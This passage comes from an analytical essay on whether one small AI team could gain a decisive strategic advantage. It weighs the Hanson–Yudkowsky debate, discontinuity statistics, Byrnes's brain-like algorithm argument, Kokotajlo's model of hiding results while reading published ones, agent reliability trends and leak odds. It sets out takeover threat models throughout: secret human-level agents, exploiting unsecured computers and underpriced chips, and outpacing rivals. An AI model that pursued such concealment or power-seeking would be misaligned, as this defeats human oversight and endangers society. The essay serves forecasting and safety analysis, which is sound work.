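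Hanson had several reasons to think that powerful architectural insights are rare. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that the rare broad ones usually depend on many small ones. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures were almost always rearrangements of old ones. He attributed the field's recent successes, such as IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, to cheaper hardware and the skilful combination of many contributions.

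He also cited Douglas Lenat, who built Eurisko, the AI system whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was content, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. He then built Cyc, a vast database of facts that people enter by hand. Yudkowsky proposed testing such systems by replacing all the English words with random symbols and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but he thought Cyc could do only a little mathematics.

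During the debate Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated existing AI from human level, though at one point he guessed that only one or two of them might be important. One of fifty secretive teams would be very unlikely to find all ten first by chance. His guess supports the second premise only if other people find and publish most of the ten, or if the early insights make the later ones much easier for the team that has them.

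### How often one step is worth ten years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress it equals at the earlier rate. A jump in the ratings of chess programs in 2007, for example, equaled a little over five years. When the group wrote its review of AGI, it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years across all technologies, on measures that people care about. It left out first appearances, because going from no scooters to one scooter counts as infinitely many years of progress.

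The count later grew. Grace (2020), reporting for AI Impacts on 37 trends, found ten events that each clearly added more than a century's progress, and five more that each added between ten and a hundred years' progress. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which also includes less clear-cut cases, lists 88 jumps of at least ten years, spread over 20 of 38 trends.

Those totals make sudden jumps look more common than they are, because the researchers looked mainly at technologies that somebody had already suggested as candidates. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a list of 50 technologies instead. It counts 12 with big jumps and assumes that a third of these would pass the stricter test for large, clear jumps. That gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, which the essay suggests may still be too high. The figure covers a technology's whole history, but the takeover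 scenario needs a jump at one particular point.

AI Impacts considers several reasons AI might be an exception. According to the "one algorithm" argument, intelligence could be simple enough to discover in one or a few steps. Natural selection found it fairly quickly, and the reasoning needed to play Go might be nearly all that other intellectual work needs. Finding the algorithm could bring a jump, unless researchers already have it in today's neural networks, in which case what remains is mostly adding hardware. AI Impacts replies that jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. It would change its mind if intelligence turned out to be an unusually simple invention and simple inventions turned out to cause jumps often.

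The "starting high" argument is based on first appearances, which the count leaves out. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to work up to that size from tiny ones. The first AGI might likewise start at a high level on some measure that was previously zero. AI Impacts doubts that this measure would be important. If AGI suddenly had a trait that could transform the economy, an older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too, and jumps in broad measures are rare.

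The same review also gives the example of a gun that would be a hundred times more valuable if its bullets travelled slightly faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who saw this would spend heavily to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive. Similarly, if AI firms can see that human-level agents are worth far more than chimp-level ones, they will all spend heavily on the last step. A small team is then unlikely to make that step cheaply, so its best hope is a step whose value its rivals can't see.

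### A simple core that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, described such a hidden step in 2025 in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind current chatbots, will never run ambitious projects unaided, however much developers improve them. He takes the human cortex as proof that a better kind of learning algorithm exists, though nobody yet knows how it works. In his account, the cortex is a more or less uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. The plan for it has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with the plan for the rest of the body.

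Byrnes guesses that an AI built on the same principles could learn from scratch on roughly one consumer graphics card, using less than a thousandth of the about 2 × 10²⁵ operations that went into GPT-4. He also guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research. At the upper end, a team of thirty could do that in a year. He reads *AI 2027* as putting the same progress at millions of person-years.

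The small team stays unnoticed in this scenario because existing LLMs would outperform a half-finished version of the new design at every task. The design would therefore attract little money or attention until it was almost complete. If Byrnes is right, a world full of cheap chimp-level agents would help hide the team.

The natural objection is that someone would already have found an idea this valuable. Byrnes concedes that such oversights are rare, but he lists some examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. These are weak comparisons, because no industry had spent billions of dollars looking for a better suitcase. His mathematical example, the Riemann hypothesis, is a closer comparison. Many able people have failed to prove this famous conjecture about prime numbers despite a million-dollar prize, yet its proof might still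 turn out to be short.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a weaker version of any new design to come first, and developers to combine it with LLMs, which would blend its gains into the existing trend. He also expects the first useful version to be inefficient and need a large cluster. He thinks someone with far more hardware should be able to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a graphics card. He adds that the core of a modern LLM is also simple enough to explain in a guide of about thirty pages, yet it took many years of research to develop.

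Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by small steps, each part of the brain's design must have been useful when it appeared. If there are twenty such parts, a developer who has found eight of them should already have a useful AI, though perhaps a slow or expensive one. Someone replied that inventors developed the modern steam engine through a series of working engines, but a person who copies its parts in a different order may have nothing that runs until the last one is in place. Both arguments are plausible, and which applies depends on whether developers invent the design in stages or copy it from the brain.

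Greenblatt put the chance of the extreme case at about 3 per cent. In that case, a team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. He thought a less extreme surprise more likely, and gave about 10 per cent to a sudden gain worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He also counted the huge investment in AI as evidence of about two to one for a slower takeoff, because people would have predicted it from the slower view but not from the sudden one. Evidence of that strength would lower someone's confidence in a sudden takeoff from 90 per cent to 82 per cent.

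Byrnes's low estimates also make it harder for a team to remain the only one with human-level AI. He expects that once the design is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train it. If so, the team that discovered the design would keep its lead only while the design stayed secret.

### How the 2008 predictions turned out

A later retrospective scored the forecasts Hanson and Yudkowsky had made in passing, to see whose view would have left a reader less surprised by events.

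| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer to events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or copies of human brains run on computers? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI projects easily share knowledge and methods? | No, their designs differ too much | Yes, designs will converge | Hanson |
| How much does computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson |
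| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | A good architecture can do without most of it | Yes | Unclear |
| Does progress come from a few insights or many? | A few | Many | Unclear |

The overall verdict slightly favoured Hanson, most clearly on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Modern AI took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose creators used graphics chips to make it much larger than would otherwise have been practical. Yudkowsky later attributed the heavy spending on computing power to researchers' limited understanding rather than to any law of computer science. That would allow for a design that needs little computing power, like the one Byrnes expects, but it doesn't explain why a small team would understand more than everyone else.

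Some readers disputed the score for sharing. The second premise depends more on whether people can share methods than on whether they can reuse or merge trained models, and people clearly can share methods. Most leading systems now use the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, so an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images at once, whoever finds it. Developers still train most new models from scratch, though, as Yudkowsky would have expected, and merging two models usually works only if they began from the same starting point.

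How much AI depends on human knowledge is harder to settle. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky counted this as support for his side. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed for narrow tools progressing quickly without much content. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II did start from human games, and LLMs learn from a large part of everything people have written. Both men seem to have been half right. A fairly simple, general architecture worked well, as Yudkowsky expected, but it needed an enormous amount of human content, as Hanson expected. Neither result obviously favours a lone team, since rivals can copy a simple published design and use much of the same content.

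### Where recent gains came from

Studies of AI training show more exactly whether progress comes from a few insights or many. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this estimate by removing key innovations one at a time from small models. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other research that the rest added less than another tenfold. Together these gains come to less than a hundredfold, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

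Most of the missing gain came from innovations that help more as models get larger, according to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by MIT FutureTech, the group that ran the experiments. The main ones were the switch to the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of the effect. If the Transformer was *N* times as efficient as the older design at the scale of 2018 and 10*N* times as efficient at the scale of 2025, measured efficiency would rise tenfold over those years even if nobody improved the algorithm.

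Byrnes estimates that other improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. If so, there seem to have been very few big insights. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, through frequent gains of about 1.2 times, occasional doublings and, rarely, a tenfold gain. Eight of the small gains are enough to multiply efficiency by four. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some hardware gains twice, but acknowledges never having trained an LLM himself.

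Better data also makes the comparison less clear. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a recent program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware and 8 from better data. The split is a guess, but Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also argues from experience, without detailed measurements, that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because the term covers both algorithms and data.

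An insight that pays off only at large scale is hard for a small team to use, or even recognise. The 2022 correction took years to appear partly because finding it required many very large training runs. Such insights favour a large laboratory, which can test ideas at a scale smaller rivals can't afford and gains the most from the ones that work. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence on scale as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to how much more is possible.

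### A steady index and a sudden score

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 166 in September 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose much more suddenly. After the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported a best score of 0.5 per cent for leading models. On 3 September it reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

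The index is good at showing whether overall ability has broken sharply from its trend, which hasn't happened so far. But averaging many tests can hide a sudden gain in one skill, and the skill that matters most here is doing research without help. The index also can't include models that companies keep secret.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly one kind of ability can go from almost absent to common. It can't show a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, because a new test has no earlier trend to extend. Percentages also make steady growth look abrupt in the middle of the scale. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, between the March and September results. The odds of success implied by these scores roughly tripled each month from March to July and rose at nearly the same rate from July to September. Three results are too few to establish a trend, but they fit fast, steady improvement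 as well as they fit a sudden breakthrough. The July result also means that one company didn't make all the progress alone.

GPT-6 Astra got a second score of 99.9 per cent on the same day, using software that managed the model's working memory through features OpenAI had designed. This change outside the model closed almost all of the remaining gap, which gives some support to the idea that a modest step can matter a great deal, at least on a single test. OpenAI knew its own model well enough to design that step, an advantage any developer has over outsiders.

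Carl Shulman's test for a break of this kind was whether it came from one local discovery or from greater spending. Outsiders can't apply it here without knowing how the companies trained their models. More is known publicly about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. Reasoning models may be the closest recent example of a broad insight, but they made the trend steeper without causing a discontinuity, and several companies soon had them.

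### From the basement to the data centre

In 2008 a local team could mean a handful of people. Yudkowsky's institute had sought money to build a self-improving AI, and he thought a desktop computer was powerful enough to run one. The leading developers of 2026 are much larger. Byrnes notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year just on training data written by experts. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, the largest AI data centre in operation has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, comparable to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

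This doesn't rule out a basement project. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ operations, very roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 to run and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Small groups can afford that, so if Byrnes is right about the brain's algorithm, hardware would not stop them. But nobody has yet shown that such an algorithm can work on a computer, and the methods that do work get better results at larger scale.

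One team is also much more likely to get well ahead if a few large laboratories do the research than if many small ones do, even if progress comes in several steps and none of them is a great insight. If four equal laboratories do all the relevant research, the chance that the same one makes two separate discoveries first is 25 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for fifty equal teams. For three discoveries, the chances are about 6 per cent and 0.04 per cent.

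A company like this still counts as a local team, because its share of the world's factories, soldiers and electricity is small even if its research share *s* is 0.25. But it is no longer obscure, since governments and competitors know where it is and try to follow its work. It also pays for its research partly by selling AI systems to everyone else.

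## What cheap intermediate systems give everyone else

The AI systems that a laboratory sells to fund its research also help its rivals with their own. The third premise is that this help is not enough to let the rest of the world keep pace once one team has human-level agents. It is the most disputed of the six premises, because in the scenario everyone has cheap agents before the team builds human-level ones.

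### Faster than everyone else combined

Hanson made his fullest case against the premise in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and that the world economy might grow much faster as a result. But he couldn't accept a "local explosion", in which a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources starts with a machine that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat, and a few weeks later the machine is powerful enough to take over the world.

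Hanson defines "intelligence" as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. In his view, brains and computers both do these tasks by combining modules that each handle a particular job. A system probably needs thousands of good modules to perform well across a wide range of tasks, or to invent well across that range. Programmers have been adding to their stock of modules since the first computers, mostly by writing new ones that resemble old ones but work in slightly different circumstances. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it. The sales pay for the team's next project, and the customers build on what they bought.

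A graph in Bostrom's book shows one system's ability rising past two flat lines. The lower line is the ability of an adult with the information and technology now available in rich countries, and the higher one is the combined ability of humanity. Hanson pointed out that the available technology includes all the other software on sale, so the flat lines imply that everyone else's tools barely improve while the project's system keeps improving. But a project can outgrow the rest of the world only if it innovates faster, and the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate. Hanson asked what would make one small project better at improving software than everyone else put together.

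Self-improvement alone doesn't settle whether one team could take over. Better software may make it easier to write still better software, but the project gains little on the world if outsiders benefit nearly as much. Secrecy would stop outsiders from building on the project's work, but it would also cost the project revenue. Hanson added that most software innovation seems to depend on hardware getting cheaper, and hardware gets cheaper for other projects too.

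He compared the idea to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000, knowing only that something powerful called industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal. That person might have pictured a single blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it. Real industry took thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in different places to run it. One reader objected that a single new idea can reorganise what already exists. Malcolm McLean, for instance, changed world trade by making the shipping container the unit of transport, using ships, trucks and ports that were already there. But anyone on the dock could see the container and copy it, so the example is better evidence that a small idea can produce a large gain than that one company can keep the gain.

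Hanson did find a sudden gain plausible for one technology, the copying of human brains onto computers. A brain copy that almost works isn't very useful, so nobody would own a slightly worse version when the first good one appeared. The third premise is easiest to defend when intermediate systems aren't very useful, and harder to defend when people already pay for them, as they do in the scenario.

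### What the new agents replace

Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the world before human-level AI arrives. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he said that at some point AI will make people and machines together twice as productive at improving AI. The two discussed how productivity might double again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year. Christiano therefore also expects very fast progress in the end, but he expects the whole field to speed up together. A team that reaches human level in such a world would be competing with an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars on research.

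Christiano's argument about funding is similar. If a team can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that would merely transform the world, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. He has also said that an AI with only a crow's general intelligence, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably outcompete people at both. If so, "chimp-level" would be a poor guide to how much such systems could help the rest of the world. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the dispute.

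The number of copies also matters less than it seems. The laboratory in the earlier example runs 20,000 human-level agents, but its competitors' computers are already running chimp-level agents. As AI Impacts noted about copied software in general, a new audio player usually replaces one that was only slightly worse, and people content with the old one are slow to switch. The team's advantage per machine is therefore only the difference in value between a human-level agent and a chimp-level one.

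A defender of the scenario might reply that training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the hardware that trained one human-level agent can immediately run a great many. AI Impacts answers this argument in the same way, though it was less sure that it had understood the argument's best form. It agrees that if human-level software had appeared at the time of writing, it would have been much better than what the world's computers were then running, and might have spread quickly to a lot of hardware.

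This makes the third premise depend on the first. If the step from chimp level to human level is large, as the first premise requires, the old agents are much worse than the new ones and the comparison with audio players fails. If there are useful agents between the two levels, the comparison holds, and the team's advantage shrinks each time its rivals can buy a better agent.

### Systems below the threshold

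Yudkowsky thinks that systems just short of human level will change much less than Christiano expects. He rejects the idea that a system with 95 per cent of the technology should have at least 10 per cent of the effect. He knows of no company that had 95 per cent of the ideas behind Amazon and now has a tenth of its market value, and no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly the same design and has a tenth of its transactions. However, these examples are about how well a company or currency itself did, while the third premise is about how much the users of weaker AI benefit. Earlier online shops could have helped their customers a great deal without surviving.

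His comparison with a nuclear reactor is more relevant. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 others, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it can grow without limit. The designs of the two reactors would look almost the same. Similarly, an AI slightly too weak to keep improving AI without people might be an ordinary product, while a slightly better one starts a runaway process. The blogger's summary gives a simpler example, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about it. Later, the same rate of progress takes it from 66 to 200 in a year, and it transforms society.

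Yudkowsky also expects laws and institutions to hold back weak AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time overall when most of the delay comes after the design. Perfect machine translation wouldn't remove legal barriers to trade and hiring across borders, and anyone using robots to build houses would still need permission to build. He has said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. These obstacles are a good reason to doubt that weak AI will double world output in four years. They are weaker reasons to doubt the third premise, because a rival laboratory doesn't need a regulator's approval to use agents to write code and run experiments.

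In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Ngo argued that we should expect few thresholds in AI development, because people can fill in for the skills AI lacks. He said early humans would likewise have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had been there to teach them culture. Yudkowsky replied that people would use pre-human-level AI only for "marginally new things", by building mostly human industries with one part done by machine. He expected business leaders to take the profits from that and not attempt anything more ambitious.

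Some arithmetic shows how both could be partly right. Suppose agents work a hundred times as fast as people on the parts of a research project they can handle, and people do the rest at normal speed. If the agents can handle half the work, the project goes about twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes 9 times as fast, at 99 per cent 50 times, and at 100 per cent 100 times. People who fill the gaps therefore make weak agents valuable, as Ngo says. But a team that jumps from 90 to 100 per cent still multiplies its speed by 11, while a team that starts from 99 per cent only doubles it. Christiano expects that by the time people leave a process altogether, they will be adding only modestly to its output, which corresponds to starting from 99 per cent. The third premise holds only if the world's tools have stopped well short of 99 per cent.

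Ngo pointed out that people at the tenth percentile of intelligence share the general design of human minds but contribute almost nothing to science. He expected narrow AI to do research better than they can, and thought it would be surprising if its progress then stopped in the small gap between them and the best scientists. Yudkowsky suspected that AI without much general intelligence would stop below even the tenth percentile. He allowed that the range from weak to brilliant human minds was a little wider than he had once thought, because DeepMind's Go programs took a couple of years to go from professional strength to beating the best human players. He still thought it would be strange to live for long with AIs that could run their own companies but were not much good at science.

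### Reading everything and publishing nothing

Hanson's objection assumes that a project must produce more than the rest of the world combined. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that this is the wrong test. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times as fast, with many projects contributing. He still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

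His argument uses a toy model in which each project produces innovations at its own rate and either publishes or hides each one. Every project can use all the public innovations and its own hidden ones. The project with the largest hidden stock can therefore use more innovations than any other project, even though the others produce more in total. If it also hides innovations faster than the second-best project, the gap between them grows. Kokotajlo added that a project's rate of innovation should rise with the number of innovations it can use, which would widen the gap further.

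A simple illustrative model shows how much depends on who can read whose results. The team has a share *s* of the world's research effort, and each unit of its effort is *m* times as productive as anyone else's. Everyone else's productivity is 1, which already includes the benefit of the intermediate systems anyone can buy. Each month the team therefore produces *sm* of research and the rest of the world produces 1 − *s*.

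If nobody exchanges results with the team, it outpaces the rest of the world only when *sm* is greater than 1 − *s*, which is equivalent to Hanson's requirement that *m* be greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*. If instead the rest of the world publishes everything and the team publishes nothing, the team has the world's results as well as its own, so its advantage grows by *sm* a month. The rest of the world would need *sm*/(1 − *s*) months to produce that much, so the team gains that many months every month.

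| Research share *s* | Productivity *m* needed with no exchange | Months gained per month if *m* = 1 | Months gained per month if *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.33 | 3.33 |

With a 5 per cent share and tenfold productivity, a team that works in isolation produces about half as much as everyone else and falls behind. If the same team reads public results and hides its own, it is more than six months ahead after a year. It doesn't have to innovate faster than the world because it can use the world's published results instead of reproducing them. This removes the strict condition in Hanson's objection. The calculation doesn't show that a six-month lead would be enough for takeover, and the lead is only in knowledge, since the team's share of the world's chips and factories stays the same.

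Cheap intermediate systems affect the model through *m*, which compares the team's tools with everyone else's. Suppose human-level agents make the team thirty times as productive as researchers with no AI at all. If the agents on the market are useless for research, *m* is 30, and a team with a 5 per cent share gains 1.6 months per month. If they triple everyone's productivity, *m* falls to 10 and the gain to 0.53 months. If they raise it tenfold, *m* is 3 and the gain is 0.16 months, or about five days. The team has the same stock of hidden results in all three cases, but a better-equipped world can rediscover them sooner.

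The calculation also assumes perfect secrecy. Kokotajlo acknowledged that leaks, spies and sales would pass innovations to others, and his case relies on leaks and spying not speeding up as much as research does. He wasn't sure whether AI would make spying easier or harder. He also noted that AI companies could go for years without a profit, and that DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year at the time. The team in the scenario keeps selling its old products, so secrecy about the new agents need not cut off its revenue as Hanson feared.

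The team also needs the rest of the world to keep publishing results it can use. If other researchers published less than about 47 per cent of their results and shared the remainder only among themselves, the team with a 5 per cent share and tenfold productivity would lose ground again. Much of the public research might also not apply if the team's design is new and unusual. In the model, the team's hidden results all differ from what others discover. If half of them are duplicates, the gain per month falls by half. Duplication can also weaken the rest of the world, since laboratories that hide results from one another may repeat the same work. If half of the rest of the world's effort is duplicated this way, the productivity the team needs with no exchange of results falls from 19-fold to 9.5-fold.

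Kokotajlo considered whether rivals might form a coalition and withhold their results from the leader. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because progress in AI depends more on a few talented people talking face to face than on millions of transactions. He also argued that a successful coalition would be another project, and could gain the decisive advantage itself. That may be true, but a coalition containing most of the world's AI researchers is not a local team, so its success would be a different scenario.

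Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* calls one of the essay's key arguments "importantly flawed" and offers an improved version, so his 30 per cent estimate shouldn't count as settled. The arithmetic of reading others' work without publishing one's own doesn't depend on that estimate, or on the comparisons with naval and air power that he used to judge how long a lead would have to be.

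### Superhuman and unreliable

Real intermediate systems have a different mix of abilities from a chimpanzee or any other animal. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of the research-level problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test written by expert mathematicians. Few people could solve even one of these problems. This result is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's suspicion that AI without much general intelligence would stop below the tenth percentile in science. The two could fit together if systems like GPT-6 Astra already have more general intelligence than he expected, or if solving problems with known answers is a poor guide to making discoveries.

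The same systems still need supervision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its research agents completed successfully. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures reliability more systematically. It times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then estimates an agent's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. An 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

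When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it estimated that the agent would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take 27 minutes. Requiring the higher success rate cut the task length by a factor of about eleven. If the same curve continued, the agent would reach 95 per cent only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. These estimates don't directly measure performance on other kinds of work, and many jobs are less tidy than METR's tasks.

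Ordinary customers can check an agent's work, but unsupervised research needs far greater reliability, as the earlier arithmetic of long projects showed. Intermediate systems can therefore be very valuable and still leave a large gain for whoever first makes them reliable. This supports the third premise better than a comparison with apes does.

But reliability has been improving steadily at several companies. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours. METR measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and considers measurements of longer horizons unreliable with its current tasks. The 80 per cent horizon has been doubling about every 4.2 months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). At that rate, a horizon of 27 minutes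 would grow to 40 hours, a full working week, in a little over two years. If the trend holds, the agents on general sale just before human-level AI would already be fairly dependable on long tasks, so the final step to human level would add less.

AI Impacts considered a related argument based on AI's uneven skills. To replace a person, a system must be good enough at every part of the job. By then, it will be far better than people at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe in all conditions might notice bicycles much better than any driver. The reply is that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with navigation. Speed is an exception. A driver who steers by hand can't use a computer's fast reactions, and a slow human reviewer limits how much a laboratory gains from very fast agents. The first team to remove the reviewer would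 get the full benefit of that speed at once.

### On sale and in use

The scenario's cheap agents are plausible because the price of a given AI ability has fallen very quickly. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, an older test of visual puzzles, at an estimated cost of about $4,500 per task. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent at $0.52 per task, and the ARC Prize Foundation verified the result. The cost per task fell more than 8,000-fold, but this overstates the general trend because the o3 run used an unusually large amount of computing and developers have since had time to prepare for the test.

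Prices might not keep falling. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that smarter systems will make computing power more expensive. If a chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100 could run a human-level software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current wages, about fifteen times what it rents for now. Rivals would then pay more to run their weaker agents too. But the price would rise only once many buyers had human-level agents, or knew that somebody did. Until then, a secretive team could run human-level agents on chips rented at the price that chimp-level agents justify.

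In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes calls such unexploited opportunities "free energy". Besides underpriced chips, they include unsecured computers and profitable businesses that nobody has started. Christiano had suggested that widely used, well-behaved AI could take these opportunities first and leave less for a dangerous system to exploit. Byrnes replies that an opportunity exists only for someone able to use it, so a world with nothing left for a mediocre AI could still hold an enormous amount for a superintelligent one. He thinks mediocre human-level AIs could run on chips all over the world for five years without using it up. Even with more stages of AI development, he argues, at least one would release enough free energy for the owner of the AI at that stage to overpower everything that came before.

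The strength of this argument depends on the size of the stages. Suppose ability increases a millionfold overall on some scale. Each stage would multiply ability by 100 if there were three equal stages, by about 16 if there were five, and by 2 if there were twenty. An agent twice as able as its rivals' agents would find some opportunities they had missed, but would find it much harder to overwhelm them all. Byrnes thinks such gradual progress is implausible because he expects researchers to discover a much better design. Someone who expects the METR trends to continue has less reason to agree.

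Whether the free energy is still there also depends on what people do with the tools they can buy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a definition of takeoff speed that measures the time from when AI "could readily automate" 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. This requires capable systems and enough computing power to run them in place of every worker, but nobody has to be using them. A world could be close to full automation by this measure while most offices, hospitals and power companies still ran as before.

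Adoption has risen much more slowly than prices have fallen. The share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same question in a US Census survey, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found faster growth among companies with revenue above $1 billion, where the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

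Even firms that use AI heavily may gain less from it than their activity suggests. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). In the model, if human-level agents make a team with a 5 per cent share thirty times as productive as unaided researchers, the team gains 0.56 months per month when intermediate tools raise everyone else's output by 180 per cent. It gains 1.2 months per month when the tools raise that output by only 30 per cent. Software releases are not AI research, so these figures only illustrate how much the result depends on finished work.

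Slow adoption would matter more if the chimp-level stage were short. The summary of Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano includes a calculation that scales 500 million years of animal evolution down to the history of AI since 1955, though its author calls this very forced. On that scale, the roughly seven million years between apes and modern humans become about one year. At the pace of the Census figures, the share of American firms using AI would rise by about six percentage points in that time. Progress in particular skills has taken longer. Go programs took about eight years to get from playing reasonably well to far surpassing people, and chess programs took about forty.

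However, these averages are a poor guide to the team's closest rivals. Anthropic claims in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and other leading laboratories have the same reasons to use their own systems. The effort that counts in the race to improve AI is concentrated in organisations that adopt new tools almost at once, so *m* is likely to be smaller than the figures for ordinary firms imply.

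Cheap intermediate systems can keep rival laboratories close behind the leader while leaving much of the world undefended against it. An AI that could find the weaknesses in a hospital's or an electricity company's computer network protects that network only after somebody runs the search and repairs what it finds. Buying the tool after an attack begins may be too late, and a team that keeps its last step to human-level AI secret gives no warning that the repairs have become urgent.

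## How long the first team would keep its lead

The fourth premise requires the first team to keep its lead long enough to use its agents. Keeping the last step secret helps, but the lead ends when another team reaches human level, whether by copying the design, stealing it or working it out independently.

### How a capability spreads

Publication is the easiest channel to close, because the team can stop publishing. Rivals learn less from products than from papers, but when a company sells a better agent, they learn that the improvement is possible and can study how the agent behaves. The team in the scenario avoids this by selling only its old products.

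Employees are harder to control, because they take what they know to their next job. Suppose each of the laboratory's 200 staff has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of passing the design to a rival, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does so in four months is about 45 per cent. If only 20 people know the design, the chance rises to 92 per cent. Withholding the design from most researchers would normally slow their work, but this matters less to a team whose agents do most of the research. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, discusses Bostrom's related argument that an AI project may have fewer disloyal members, because employees have interests of their own while the parts of an AI system can all share one goal. That helps the team only if its agents share the team's goal.

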